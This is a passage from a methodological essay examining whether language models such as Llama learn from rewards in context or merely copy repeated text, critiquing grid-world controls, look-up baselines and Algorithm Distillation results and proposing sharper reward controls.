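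Later findings on model size are mixed. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that small models can't adopt flipped labels because their predictions stay tied to the ordinary meanings of the words. But *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that even models of 1.2 to 1.4 billion parameters could learn flipped labels when the answer depended on knowledge given in the context. So a model that fails to follow reversed rewards in one task may still learn from rewards in another. In a grid world, the instructions and the place where episodes end may outweigh the altered rewards, much as the meaning of "positive" outweighs a false label.

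Kossen and colleagues repeated the random-label test with log probabilities and reached a different conclusion from Min and colleagues. The largest model they tested, LLaMa-2-70B, predicted worse with random labels in all nine tasks. The difference ranged from 0.04 to 0.80 nats at the maximum number of examples. They suggest four reasons why the earlier test missed much of this:

- It measured accuracy, which can stay the same while the model's confidence changes.
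- It used 16 examples by default, but the effect grows with more.
- It included only one model above 20 billion parameters, and larger models react more.
- Some models were close to guessing even with the true labels, so false ones could do little harm.

The choice of measure also matters in Kwon and colleagues' work. They gave six models the same earlier programming attempts with true, random or flipped scores. They counted a task as reward-sensitive if the model did better with true scores than with random scores, flipped scores or no earlier attempts. Only 14 of 360 combinations of task and model qualified, with ties counted as not reward-sensitive. Yet the scores did shift the log probabilities of Qwen-3.5-9B, one of the six models. This effect would have looked almost absent if they had measured only task success.

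Sensitivity to false labels doesn't prove that a model is learning, though. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) offers a theoretical explanation in which larger models take in more features of the prompt, so noise distracts them more easily. In the A, A, B, B example, distraction might move A's probability from 0.905 towards 0.5, but it wouldn't explain a further fall to 0.095. The model would have to favour the action that the new rewards support. A control with a different preferred action is therefore more informative than one with no preferred action.

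### Averaging over runs, draws and trials

Measuring the reward effect on the same action in the same run removes much of the variation between runs. Suppose the log probabilities in three runs are −0.2, −0.9 and −1.6 with true rewards, and −0.5, −1.2 and −1.9 in the control. The agent was much more predictable in some runs than in others, but the reward effect is 0.3 nats in each. An unpaired comparison would make this consistent difference harder to detect because the log probabilities vary so much between runs.

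The choices within a run share a history, so they aren't independent observations. The experimenter should average the reward effect within each run and treat the run as one data point. Schulz did this with pairs of model copies and computed the confidence interval with a paired bootstrap, which draws new samples from the observed pairs, with repeats allowed, and records how much the average varies.

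Schulz tested significance with a sign-flip test. If the rewards made no difference, a positive effect in a run would be as likely as a negative one of the same size. The test tries every combination of plus and minus signs, and the p-value is the fraction of combinations whose average is at least as far from zero as the real one. If the effect is positive in all n runs, only two of the 2ⁿ combinations are that extreme. Five runs therefore can't give a p-value below 0.0625, while six can reach 0.031. Schulz's 16 positive pairs gave 0.00003.

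A random control needs several draws for each history, because one draw may be unusual. In the A, A, B, B example, the rewards 1, 1, 0, 0 can be ordered in six ways. If the agent next picks A, the value learner's reward effect is 0 nats with the original order and 2.25 with the complete reversal. The average over all six orders is 0.79, so a single shuffle could make the effect look absent or nearly three times too large. Kossen and colleagues averaged their results over 500 random sets of examples. More draws make the estimate for a run more precise but don't increase the number of runs.

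The order of averaging matters too. The experimenter should average A's log probability over the six shuffles, because the reward effect is defined using log probabilities. Averaging A's probability first gives 0.5, and the reward effect comes out as 0.59 instead of 0.79. The effect also depends on the control. Removing the rewards leaves the value learner at 0.5 and gives an effect of 0.59, while reversing them gives 2.25. A reward effect therefore means little unless the experimenter reports which control produced it.

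A curve of the reward effect over trials shows when the rewards begin to matter. If the instructions are the same, the curve must start at exactly zero, because the two prompts are identical until the first reward. Any other starting value points to a mistake in the prompts or the scoring. Later, the effect should be largest at the choices where the rewards add the most information, such as those soon after a reversal. If it is just as large at choices that the rewards can't help predict, the altered text is probably disrupting the model more generally.

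Some companies don't provide their models' token probabilities. The experimenter can then estimate an action's probability by asking for the next action many times from the same recorded history and counting the answers. With 100 samples, the estimate for an action with a true probability of 0.905 has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish it from 0.095. Smaller effects need many more samples. Kwon and colleagues took 500 samples per condition, and falsely giving the worst attempt a top score raised the share of answers that reproduced it from 2.5 to 3.0 per cent. For a single task, the standard error of each figure would be about 0.7 points, so detecting a difference of this size takes many tasks.

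Sampling temperature also affects the result. It controls how random a model's answers are, and a setting of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. At a temperature of 0.8, the value learner's 0.905 would become 0.943. An action that never appears in the samples has an estimated probability of zero, whose logarithm is undefined. Adding 0.5 to every action's count avoids this problem but introduces a small bias. The experimenter can also compare the probabilities directly instead of their logarithms.

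## Grid-world results, and what copying could explain

Demircan and colleagues tested Llama on three control versions of their small-grid log, which kept the actions the same but used random rewards, no rewards, or rewards with their signs swapped. Llama predicted the agents' moves best with the true rewards, and the researchers concluded that it had "integrated reward information to predict actions". But the random rewards also made the log less repetitive, which would lower the accuracy of a model that only copies. The other two controls don't make the log less repetitive, and their effects were small.

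### The agents and the prompt

The experiment used 50 separate Q-learning agents. Each learned to cross a 5×5 grid from a fixed start to a fixed goal by moving up, down, left or right. Entering the goal earned +1 and ended the episode. Every other move, including one into a wall, earned −1. The learning rate was 0.1 and the discount factor was 0.99. The share of moves the agents made at random fell linearly to zero over the first 15 episodes.

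Llama's prompt opened with the question "What is the next object in the following sequence?" It then described a two-dimensional grid with four actions and stated the aim of reaching the goal in as few steps as possible. Next came the log, written in sentences such as "You are at 0, 1. You go left. You get -1 points." Each episode ended with its total points. The sample that Demircan and colleagues print has a total of −3, which means that the agent took five moves, four at −1 and one at +1.

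This wording makes copying more likely. The opening question asks for the continuation of a sequence, and a model that copies action sequences is doing just that. The stated aim doesn't mention points either. (In their Two-Step Task, by contrast, the prompt told Llama that it was an optimal reinforcement learning agent and should get as many points as possible.)

In the task description the start is fixed, but in the printed sample the first episode starts at 0, 1 and the second at 1, 1. The sample is probably only an illustration, because Demircan and colleagues describe random starts as an addition in a later 7×7 grid. The discrepancy matters because a settled agent's episodes can only be identical if they all start in the same place.

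### Results with the true and altered rewards

With the true rewards, Llama gave the agents' moves a higher probability as the log grew. Part of this rise comes simply from the falling share of random moves. To see how large that part could be, suppose a predictor knows from the start which move has the highest Q-value in every cell, and also knows the share of random moves, ε. If the random moves are spread evenly over the four directions, the best move has a probability of 1 − 0.75ε and each of the others has ε/4. The average probability that this predictor gives to the agent's actual move is then:

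(1 − 0.75ε)² + 3(ε/4)²

This is 0.28 when 80 per cent of moves are random, 0.44 at 50 per cent, 0.73 at 20 per cent and 1 when none are. The comparison between prompts is therefore much more informative than the rise.

| Control prompt | Llama's predictions compared with true rewards | Reported size |
|---|---|---|
| Random: each reward +1 or −1, whatever the agent did | Worse | Two curves on an axis from 0 to 1, with no figure for the gap |
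| Removed: no reward information | No different while the agents explored, worse later | Plotted on an axis that ends at 0.07 |
| Sign-swapped: +1 for ordinary moves, −1 at the goal | Worse, but by less than with rewards removed | Plotted on the same axis |

The axis for the last two controls shows the difference in probability between the original prompt and the control, from −0.01 to 0.07. So removing the rewards lowered the average probability of the agent's move by about 7 percentage points at most, and swapping the signs lowered it by less. The gap for random rewards is visible on an axis more than ten times as long, which suggests that random rewards lowered the probability most. However, Demircan and colleagues don't compare the three controls directly or report a significance test for any of them.

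The reward effect is a difference in log probabilities, so equal drops in probability can give different reward effects. A fall from 0.90 to 0.83 is a reward effect of 0.08 nats, while a fall from 0.30 to 0.23 is 0.27 nats. A 7-point drop averaged over 50 runs therefore can't show whether the model lost a little confidence in a settled route or a lot at an uncertain choice.

The plots also average results by step, not by episode, so a single point can combine agents at very different stages of learning. By step 200, for example, one agent might have finished exploring while another was still in its tenth episode. This makes it harder to tell exactly when the rewards began to matter.

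### The same test on two other models

In their 2024 preprint, Demircan and colleagues listed tests on other models as future work. The published version adds results for two, Google's Gemma-2-27B and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72B. Both predicted the grid agents' moves better with the true rewards than with random ones, as Llama had.

This makes it unlikely that the result depends on something peculiar to Llama. It does little to distinguish reward learning from copying, because the published replications compare only true and random rewards. If random rewards also disrupt copying, they should produce the same gap in all three models even if the models are only copying.

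### Random rewards break up repeated text

Demircan and colleagues don't discuss this possibility. The argument and the calculations that follow are inferences from their description of the task, not measurements of Llama.

The longest direct route on a 5×5 grid runs from one corner to the opposite one and takes eight moves. Once an agent settles on such a route, each episode in the true log has the same positions, moves and rewards (seven of −1, then one of +1), so the text is identical except for the episode number.

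In the random log, the positions and moves still repeat but the rewards don't. If +1 and −1 are equally likely, the chance that two episodes have the same string of eight rewards is 1/2⁸, or 1/256. With ten earlier episodes on the same route, the chance that at least one matches the latest episode is about 4 per cent.

How much this hurts a copying model depends on how much text the model matches. The words just before each move, such as "You are at 2, 3. You go", contain no reward, so a model that matches only those words would copy equally well from both logs. A model that matches text further back would soon have to match rewards too. Of the ten earlier episodes, an average of five would match on the latest reward, 2.5 on the latest two, and 0.6 on the latest four.

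A toy example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the agent has visited a cell ten times before. On six of those visits it was still exploring, and it went up twice. On the other four it had settled, and it went up every time. A copying model predicts the next move by weighting each earlier visit. Each weight starts at 1 and doubles for every step before that visit that exactly matches the current text, counting back at most three steps and stopping at the first mismatch. The exploring visits came by other routes, so their weights stay at 1.

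With the true rewards, all three steps match for each settled visit, so each of those visits has a weight of 8. The probability of going up is (2 + 4 × 8) / (6 + 4 × 8) = 0.89. With random rewards, each step has an even chance of matching. The average weight of a settled visit drops to 2.5, and the probability of going up averages 0.73 over all possible reward strings. Random rewards therefore make the model 16 percentage points worse at predicting the agent, even though the model does not treat +1 as better than −1.

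The exact numbers depend on the invented weights. But this kind of copying would produce a gap between true and random rewards, so the gap in Llama's predictions can't rule it out.

The confound is weaker if the agents' routes kept changing after exploration ended. There are 70 direct routes of eight moves between opposite corners, all equally good. If a Q-learner's estimates start at zero and nearly every move loses a point, its estimates for moves it has rarely tried are too high, so it may switch between these routes for some time before it settles on one. Demircan and colleagues describe the action sequences as becoming more deterministic over time, but they don't report how many episodes were exact repeats. Counting those episodes in the 50 logs would show how much repeated text the random rewards could have broken up.

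### Contradictory text

Random rewards also make the log inconsistent. The prompt tells the model to reach the goal quickly, but in half of the episodes, reaching it gives a reward of −1. About half of the ordinary moves, including moves into walls, receive +1. The same move from the same cell can receive +1 in one episode and −1 in the next, with no explanation in the prompt.

The closing totals add to the problem because old totals would contradict the new rewards, while recalculated ones would vary between episodes and break up another piece of repeated text. Demircan and colleagues don't say which they used.

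Such a log could make a model less certain, and so worse at predicting the agent's moves, even if the model hadn't learned which moves earn reward.

### Removed rewards

Removing the rewards avoids the contradictions and leaves the settled episodes identical, so a model that copies exact text can still match every earlier trip along the same route. This control therefore deserves more weight than the one with random rewards, even though its effect was smaller.

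Removing the points doesn't rule out copying, though, because it may also shorten the prompt. One step of the log has 12 words, and four of them are in the sentence about points. If Demircan and colleagues deleted the whole sentence, the log and each repeated passage in it became about a third shorter. A model that grows more confident with the length of a match would then be less confident.

The toy example can include this if the weight of an earlier visit doubles for every 12 matching words instead of every matching step. With the true rewards, three matching steps contain 36 words, so the weight is still 8. With the rewards removed, they contain only 24 words, so the weight is 4 and the probability of going up falls from 0.89 to 0.82. This drop of about 8 points is roughly the largest difference that the published axis could show. The agreement is a coincidence of the chosen weights,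 but the example shows that copying could produce an effect of this size.

The timing also fits copying. Removing the rewards made no difference while the agents were exploring and the log contained few long repeats. It mattered only later, whereas learning from reward should help most while an agent is still working out its route.

The lack of an early effect is not strong evidence against reward learning, however. At the start of exploration, even a perfect predictor can do little better than chance, averaging 0.28 when 80 per cent of moves are random. Until an agent first reaches the goal, every reward is −1, so the rewards can't show where the goal is. When only 20 per cent of moves are random, a perfect predictor averages 0.73, which leaves plenty of room for a difference, so the lack of an effect in the last few exploring episodes is stronger evidence than in the first few.

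Replacing the rewards with "[hidden]" would separate the two explanations. If Llama predicted as well with the placeholder as with the true rewards, the length of the text would explain the effect of removing them. If it still did worse, the reward values must have contributed.

### Sign-swapped rewards

The sign-swapped prompt is the cleanest of the three comparisons. It has the same number of words as the original, and its settled episodes repeat just as exactly, with seven rewards of +1 followed by one of −1. The toy copying model gives the same prediction for both prompts, so if Llama only copied in this way, the swap should have had no effect.

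Swapping the rewards had a small effect. Demircan and colleagues' sentence reporting it is garbled, but it makes clear that the effect was smaller than that of removing the rewards. That order is surprising for a model that learns from reward, because such a model has no reason to prefer one move over another without rewards, while swapped rewards should lead it to prefer the wrong moves. In the example with two options and four choices, reversing the rewards had nearly four times the effect of removing them.

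The grid differs from that example because every ordinary move gives +1 after the swap. A value learner that reads the log therefore raises its estimates for the moves the agent made most often, which are those along the settled route, and it would keep predicting them for most of the episode. It would clearly predict a different move only at the last step, because the move into the goal has given −1 every time, while other moves from the same cell gave +1 when the agent tried them during exploration.

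Averaging over all steps hides much of this. Suppose a model gives the agent's final move a probability of 0.9 with true rewards and 0.1 with swapped ones, and predicts the other seven moves equally well in both prompts. Its average falls by 0.8 / 8 = 0.1. The published axis ends at 0.07, so Llama probably didn't reverse its prediction at the goal to this extent. A partial reversal, say from 0.9 to 0.6, would lower the average by about 0.04 and would fit on the plot. Demircan and colleagues could settle this by scoring the final moves separately in the data they already have.

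The small effect could also come from the wording. In the swapped log, the agent is told to reach the goal quickly and then loses a point each time it does. This mismatch may make a model slightly less certain without changing which move it ranks highest.

### The goal is visible in every prompt

All three controls leave the ends of the episodes in place, so a model can still find the goal and follow the instruction to get there quickly, without copying a route or using the rewards. The controls can't detect this strategy, which would tend to make all their effects smaller.

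The visible goal could also explain the weak effect of swapped signs in another way. The only +1 in an episode marks the goal in the true log, and the only −1 marks it in the swapped log. A model could use that single reward as a marker regardless of its sign, so swapping the signs would barely affect its performance. Removing the rewards would remove the marker, and random rewards would add false markers across the grid. This strategy would produce roughly the same pattern of results as Llama's, even though it uses the rewards only as markers in the text.

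### A control that isolates the meaning of reward

True rewards repeat from episode to episode and favour the route that the agent takes, while random rewards do neither. To separate the effects of these two differences, an experimenter needs one prompt that changes the meaning of the rewards but keeps the repetition, and another that keeps the meaning but removes the repetition.

For the first, the experimenter can move the +1 from the goal to another cell, such as the third on the agent's route, and leave it there for the whole log. Entering that cell always gives +1, and every other move gives −1, including the move into the goal. A settled eight-move episode still has seven rewards of −1 and one of +1, so its total is still −6. The text is the same length as before and repeats just as exactly.

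A model that copies would make the same predictions as with the true rewards, but a value learner's predictions would change from the fifth move on, when the agent has passed the rewarded cell and could turn back for another point. Going back and forth repeatedly loses one point and earns one, whereas continuing to the goal only loses points. The test is fair only if the log includes the reward for turning back, so the agent must have turned back at least once while exploring.

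In the second prompt, the experimenter breaks the repetition without changing what the rewards mean. Each −1 becomes −0.9 or −1.1 at random, and each +1 becomes +0.9 or +1.1. Eight rewards can again form 256 possible strings, so an exact match is as rare as with random rewards, but the goal is still clearly the only place that gives a positive reward. The other prompts should also use one decimal place ("-1.0") so that the numbers have the same length.

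| Rewards in the prompt | Settled episodes repeat exactly | Agent's route pays best | Model that copies long passages | Model that learns from reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Yes | Yes | Predicts well | Predicts well |
| True with small variations | No | Yes | Predicts worse | Predicts well |
| Wrong but consistent | Yes | No | Predicts well | Predicts worse |
| Random | No | No | Predicts worse | Predicts worse |

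The first and last rows are the original comparison, where the expected results are the same whether a model learns from reward or copies. In the middle rows, the expected results for the two kinds of model are opposite. A model that partly learns from reward and partly copies would predict worse in both middle rows, and the sizes of the two drops would show roughly how much each strategy contributes.

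Moving the +1 on this grid isn't enough to test whether the model learns from reward while the instructions and the way episodes end still indicate the goal. The prompt would also have to state that the aim is to earn points, and the grid would need two exits, as in the corridor example.

Demircan and colleagues didn't run a control with wrong but consistent rewards. The nearest published test is probably the flipped-score condition of Kwon and colleagues, who calculated every false score with a fixed rule, so identical programs would always get the same score. Showing the model earlier attempts with true scores gave better results than showing it no earlier attempts in 147 of the 360 combinations of task and model. In 133 of those 147, random or flipped scores did at least as well as true ones.

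This shows that most of the benefit came from the attempts rather than their scores, but each program is a single action, so the model had no sequence of actions to copy. Kwon and colleagues also ran a task with many steps, ScienceWorld, in which a model carries out simple science experiments by typing commands. Qwen-3.5-9B again did much better with a history than without one, even when its past results were flipped. But the model chose its own actions, so the histories differed between conditions.

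Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, report the opposite result. They prompted OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models with the models' own earlier answers and the reward for each, on tasks that included ScienceWorld, and the models did worse without the rewards. This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the rewards' meaning either, because the model wrote the answers, so changing the rewards could also change every later entry in its history. In the condition without rewards, they also told the model to give an answer unlike its earlier ones, so the instructions may have caused part of the drop.

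### Why a null result wouldn't settle the question

If someone ran the wrong-but-consistent control on the original grid and Llama's predictions didn't change, an inability to learn from reward would be only one of several possible explanations.

The most important one concerns the prediction task itself. In episode after episode of the control log, the agent passes a cell worth +1 point and continues to a goal worth −1. A good predictor should infer that this agent doesn't respond to the rewards and expect it to take the same route again. Such a predictor might correctly identify the +1 cell and still show a reward effect of zero, because the task is to predict what the agent will do, not what would earn the most points.

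Evidence that the agent ignores the false rewards builds up over the log, so the best place to look for a reward effect is near the start. An experimenter could also end the recorded history there and ask the model which move would earn more.

A model that can use rewards in tasks that require them may also not use them on this grid, where the positions alone are enough to predict the agent's move. Another problem is that, late in the log, both prompts may push the prediction close to certainty. If repetition alone gives the agent's move a probability of 0.98, true rewards can add at most 2 percentage points.

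Kwon and colleagues have a similar difficulty explaining their own weak effects on task success. They write that a model might be unable to read the reward, or might read it and still follow its own preference about which attempt to imitate. They say their experiment doesn't distinguish between the two. In 213 of their 360 combinations, the earlier attempts brought no improvement even with true scores, so false scores had no improvement to reduce.

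An experimenter can narrow the possibilities by asking the model about the log, for example how many points the agent received for going up from a certain cell. Wrong answers would suggest that the model can't retrieve the rewards reliably. Right answers alongside a null result would mean that it can retrieve them but doesn't use them to predict the agent's actions. The experimenter can also give the same model a task that can't be solved without the rewards, such as the corridor with two exits. If the model responds to the rewards there but not on the grid, the grid is the more likely cause of the null result.

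The number of runs also limits how small an effect the experiment can detect. If the difference between prompts has a standard deviation of 0.1 across runs, 50 runs give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.03 on either side of the average. An average difference of zero would rule out an effect of 0.07 but not one of 0.02. Demircan and colleagues reported effects of at most a few hundredths from removing and swapping the rewards, so an experiment with 50 runs could miss an effect nearly that large.

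## Ruling out copying from the best-rewarded episode

A real reward effect doesn't necessarily show that a model learns values. Swapping the payments in the house log changed the predictions of both retrieval and value learning. A model that only retrieves would fit Moeini and colleagues' broad definition of in-context reinforcement learning, but it would have no value estimates and so no use for the TD errors that Demircan and colleagues claim to have found in Llama.

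### The dispute over Algorithm Distillation

The same doubt came up earlier about transformers trained specifically to learn from reward. In *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) ran ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms on many tasks and saved each agent's history, from its poor first episodes to its good last ones. They trained a transformer to predict the agents' actions from stretches of history that covered several episodes. They then froze its weights and let it play new tasks with only its own recent moves and rewards in its context. Its scores rose from episode to episode, and they concluded that it had learned a reinforcement learning algorithm.

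One of their tasks, Dark Room, is a 9×9 grid in which the agent knows its coordinates but not where the goal is. Each episode starts in the centre and lasts 20 steps. The agent gets 1 point for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else. Versions of Dark Room differ only in the position of the goal, so there are only 81.

Critics objected that a much simpler rule would do. The model can wander more or less at random until it gets a reward of 1, then read the coordinates of that reward from its context and go back there in every later episode. Every cell is within eight moves of the centre, so this rule plays almost perfectly after a single success. It estimates no values and wouldn't help in a task that wasn't about finding a fixed place. The critics said they would be more impressed if a transformer trained on Dark Room could learn a different kind of task, such as collecting keys and unlocking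 boxes.

This rule isn't action copying, because the model can take a route that no earlier episode contains. It uses the rewards only to identify a location.

Laskin and colleagues also trained a transformer on histories from experts that already knew their task. In Dark Room its scores stayed flat or got worse. They attributed this to the experts never searching for the goal, which left the transformer with no examples of the searching it needed at the start of a new task. The critics agreed that it failed to explore, but thought the result fitted their own account just as well. In their view, every expert episode succeeds, so the training data contain no failures from which the transformer could learn that different rewards call for different actions. It may pick a likely goal and keep going there even though it gets no points.

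The comparison suggests that the training histories need to include failures, but it doesn't show how the transformer uses rewards once it has learned to use them. Training on expert actions doesn't necessarily prevent in-context reinforcement learning. *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues) reported it in a transformer trained to predict optimal actions.

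Another experiment started the context with episodes from an agent at some stage of its training, from nearly random to nearly expert. The transformer trained on learning histories improved on all of these until it was close to optimal, while the one trained on experts stayed near the level it was given. The improvement rules out a model that just continues at the average level of its context, but it doesn't rule out retrieval. The transformer kept playing after the prepared episodes, so it could have improved by repeating its best episode with an occasional random change, since any change that scored better would give it a new best episode to repeat.

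People who discussed the critique raised several other points. One was that both sides could be partly right, with a simple rule explaining some of the improvement and a learned algorithm the rest. Another concerned Watermaze, a three-dimensional maze in which the transformer sees only images and the goal can be anywhere in a continuous space. The critics replied that the goal still stays put from one episode to the next, so returning to it would work there too. (Recognising the place from images is harder than reading coordinates, though, so the rule has to be less simple.)

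Third, the transformer learned faster than the agents it was supposed to imitate, which is odd for a faithful imitator. Copying the last good run would explain this. Laskin and colleagues' explanation is that the original algorithm spread its experience over 100 parallel copies of the agent, so each copy's history shows fast progress for the number of steps it took. They also sped up learning by training on only every tenth episode of a history. Both explanations are plausible, so the speed alone can't show whether the transformer was copying.

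In Dark Key-to-Door, one of the harder tasks, the agent starts from a random cell and has to find an invisible key and then an invisible door. There are 6,561 combinations of key and door positions, and the transformer did nearly optimally on mostly new ones after training on fewer than 2,000. Because the starting cell is random, repeating an old episode move by move is useless. But remembering the two cells and visiting them in order would still work, and none of the grid tasks makes the agent weigh a large reward against a more reliable one. The results are therefore good evidence that the transformers used reward, but much weaker evidence that they learned values.

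### The look-up model

A reviewer of Demircan and colleagues' paper raised a similar possibility about Llama, and they turned it into the look-up model. The model finds the past episode with the highest total reward. In state s, it gives an action a logit (an unscaled score) of 1 if the agent took that action in s during that episode, and 0 otherwise. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

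P(a | s) = exp(m(s,a)/τ) / Σ exp(m(s,b)/τ)

Here m(s,a) is the logit, the sum runs over the available actions b, and τ is the temperature, which Demircan and colleagues fitted to Llama's behaviour. If one of four directions matches, it has a probability of 0.95 at a temperature of 0.25 and 0.48 at a temperature of 1. If the best episode never passed through s, each direction has a probability of 0.25 at any temperature.

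They compared the look-up model with Q-learning on Llama's own choices, apparently those from the Two-Step Task, and Q-learning fitted better. But on the small grid, where they ran their reward controls, the look-up model's predictions were very similar to Llama's, so retrieval is a serious alternative explanation there.

To distinguish TD learning from looking up the best episode, they moved to a 7×7 grid and started each episode in a random cell. The look-up model stayed at around chance, while Llama still learned to predict the Q-learning agent's actions. They took this as a sign that Llama was not just looking up the best episode but "indeed doing TD learning".

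The first half of that conclusion is well supported, but the look-up model was almost bound to fail on this grid. If the larger grid has the same rewards as the small one, the best-rewarded episode is the shortest. With random starts, that is usually an episode that started near the goal. An agent that starts next to the goal and steps straight in gets +1, the highest possible total. The look-up model then favors an action in only one cell and picks at random in the other 47. On the small grid the start is fixed, so the best episode covers the whole route.

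A fairer version of retrieval would take every past visit to the agent's current cell, add up the rewards from that visit to the end of the episode, and repeat the action from the visit with the highest sum. A short episode elsewhere on the grid wouldn't affect the choice. This rule could do well on the 7×7 grid, and Demircan and colleagues don't report testing it.

### Copying the usual action in each cell

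Random starts also don't exclude a simpler rule that ignores reward. A per-state copier predicts whatever the agent did most recently, or most often, in the current cell. This works wherever the episode began, as long as the agent has been in that cell before. An induction head that matches the words "You are at 2, 3. You go" would behave roughly this way.

On a 7×7 grid, such a copier would soon have many earlier moves to copy. If the goal is in a corner, the average direct route from a random cell takes about six moves. Fifteen direct episodes contain about 92 moves, nearly two for each of the 48 cells where the agent can start, and the earlier, less direct episodes add more. Routes from different cells also merge as they approach the goal, so even a model that looks for matches several steps long would find them near the end of an episode.

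Demircan and colleagues also analyzed cells that the agent had already visited, but in the middle of episodes that started elsewhere. The look-up model guessed at random in these cells. Llama gave the agent's actions a considerably higher probability, and its probabilities matched those of the Q-learning agent, including the agent's share of random moves. This is good evidence against look-up from a single episode, but not against per-state copying, because the log contained the agent's earlier choices in those cells.

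The match with the agent's probabilities is also weak evidence against copying. If 20 per cent of the agent's moves are random, it makes its preferred move from a cell 85 per cent of the time. A copier that counts past moves in that cell will approach the same figure, because the counts estimate the agent's policy. Q-learning would have a clear advantage only in cells where the agent's preference had changed recently or which it had visited very few times.

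The paper describes no test, on either grid, of a per-state copier that ignores reward. The closest model is a repetition model that counts past actions in each state, but Demircan and colleagues report fitting it only in the Two-Step Task. They also report no reward controls on the 7×7 grid, which provides the evidence against look-up. The evidence that the language model doesn't ignore reward therefore comes from the small grid, where look-up explains the predictions well.

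It would be a bit strange, though not impossible, for Llama to retrieve episodes on one grid and copy cell by cell on the other. A large transformer could use one strategy when the other doesn't help. Heading for the cell where episodes end would also work on both grids, without using the rewards.

Two additions would make the 7×7 result much more informative. The easier one is to run two per-state copiers on the existing logs, one that repeats the latest action taken in each state and one that repeats the most common action, and check whether Llama does better. The other is to give Llama the same logs with altered rewards. Scoring first visits to a cell separately would also help, because a per-state copier has no earlier action to copy there, although a model that heads for the goal could still do well.

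### A log with three different predictions

A small example shows how an experimenter could tell these rules apart. A landing has three doors, and going through any of them ends the episode. The agent starts each episode either on the landing or in the attic above it.

> Episode 1: You are in the attic. You go down. You get 10 points. You are on the landing. You go left. You get 0 points. Episode over.
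>
> Episode 2: You are on the landing. You go right. You get 4 points. Episode over.
>
> Episode 3: You are on the landing. You go ahead. You get 1 point. Episode over.
>
> Episode 4: You are on the landing. You go ahead. You get 1 point. Episode over.
>
> Episode 5: You are on the landing. You go

The look-up model picks left because the agent went left from the landing in Episode 1, which has the highest total. It does so even though the 10 points in that episode came from the attic stairs. A per-state copier picks ahead, which is both the most recent and the most common action on the landing.

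Q-learning picks the right-hand door. With all values starting at 0 and a learning rate of 0.5, one pass through the log gives values of 0 for left, 2 for right and 0.75 for ahead. The 10 points raise the value of going down from the attic, which doesn't affect the choice of door.

Changing one reward at a time makes the difference clearer still:

| Rule | Original log | Attic stairs pay 0 instead of 10 | Right door pays 0 instead of 4 |
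|---|---|---|---|
| Look-up from the best episode | Left | Right | Left |
| Per-state copying | Ahead | Ahead | Ahead |
| Q-learning | Right | Right | Ahead |

The look-up model responds to reward, but to the wrong one. Its choice of door changes when the stairs stop giving a reward, but not when the right door stops giving one. Q-learning does the opposite. An experimenter who changed all the rewards at once could easily miss this difference, so it's worth including at least one control that changes only a reward the next action can't affect.

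The fairer version of retrieval also chooses the right-hand door here, because 4 points is the most that followed any earlier visit to the landing. Random rewards would distinguish this rule from Q-learning. Suppose the right-hand door gives 4 points once and then nothing for the next nine visits, while the door ahead always gives 1. The retrieval rule still prefers the right-hand door because of that one reward. Q-learning switches to the door ahead, since the right-hand door has given only 0.4 points on average.

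### Retrieval baselines in other work

Published retrieval baselines differ a lot in how much they can do. *Large Language Models Can Implement Policy Iteration* (Brooks, Walls and colleagues) used Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, to play six small games. Codex predicted what would happen after each possible action, step by step, based on examples of past moves in its prompt. A separate program then added up the predicted rewards, discounting later ones, and took the action with the highest total.

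One of their baselines, the Matching Model, replaces Codex with a search of the agent's history. To predict a reward or the next state, it finds the most recent time the agent took the same action in the same state and returns what happened then. To predict the agent's next action, it uses the most recent visit to the state. If it finds no match, it stops the simulation.

Despite its name, this does more than copy, because it still compares actions by their simulated rewards and can join moves from different episodes. In the house log, for example, it simulates going right from the hall to the study and then right again for 10 points. That beats going left, so it goes right, even though the agent's latest move from the hall was left.

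The Matching Model chooses the wrong move in the pantry. If it simulates going right, it reaches the hall. The agent's latest move there was left, so the simulation returns to the pantry. The latest move from the pantry was also left, so the simulation then enters the yard and earns 1 point. With a discount factor of 0.8, this route is worth 0.8² × 1 = 0.64, while going left straight to the yard is worth 1. The Matching Model therefore picks left, whereas Q-learning picks right. If the agent's latest move from the hall had been right, the simulation would have reached the garden, and going right from the pantry would have been worth 6.4.

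Another baseline, "No argmax", is closer to the look-up model. It shows Codex only recent episodes whose total reward passed a set threshold, and Codex imitates them to choose the next action. The agent acts at random until it has had three successes.

Imitating the best-rewarded episode works only once there are good episodes to imitate. In a game with two aliens to shoot down, Brooks and colleagues' full method first learned to hit one, then built on that to hit both. The imitating version had only one or two fully successful episodes to imitate by the end of training.

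Their full method was the only one that learned good policies in all six games. They credit Codex's ability to generalise to states it hasn't seen, which exact matching can't do. In one game, each state includes an irrelevant number that changes at random, which turns 8 positions into 64 different states. The explanation is reasonable, but the result is weak evidence about whether a language model learns values by itself. The surrounding program chose the best action, and each method played its own games, so the methods learned from different histories. In an action-prediction test, by contrast, every baseline can read the same log as the language model.

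### From weak to strong baselines

How much a retrieval test shows depends on which rule the model beats. The baselines below run roughly from weakest to strongest, and the last column gives a change to the task that should expose each one. The order isn't strict because heading for the usual end point, which uses no reward, would probably do far better on the 7×7 grid than look-up from the best episode.

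| Baseline | How it uses reward | What should make it fail |
|---|---|---|
| Commonest action in the whole log | Not at all | Different actions are best in different states |
| Latest or commonest action in the same state | Not at all | Rewards have just reversed, or the state is new |
| Heading for the place where episodes end | Not at all | There are two exits and one is bad |
| Action from the best-rewarded episode | To rank whole episodes | Starts vary, or the reward came from an unrelated move |
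| Returning to a place that gave a reward | To mark a place | Several places pay different amounts or pay by chance |
| Action with the best result from the same state onwards | To rank what followed each visit | The best route combines parts of two episodes, or one payout was lucky |
| Matching past moves and adding up simulated rewards | To compare simulated futures | Outcomes vary by chance, or recent behaviour was poor |

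Each baseline should get its own fitted temperature, as the look-up model did. Otherwise a rule might lose to the language model only because its probabilities are too extreme, even if it ranks the actions just as well. Even with a temperature, the look-up model gives the same probability after one supporting visit as after twenty, so Llama could beat it just by giving its top action a higher probability as the log gets longer. Scoring each rule's top-ranked action as well as its log probability shows whether the baseline picked the wrong action.

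## Comparing reward-learning and repetition models of choice

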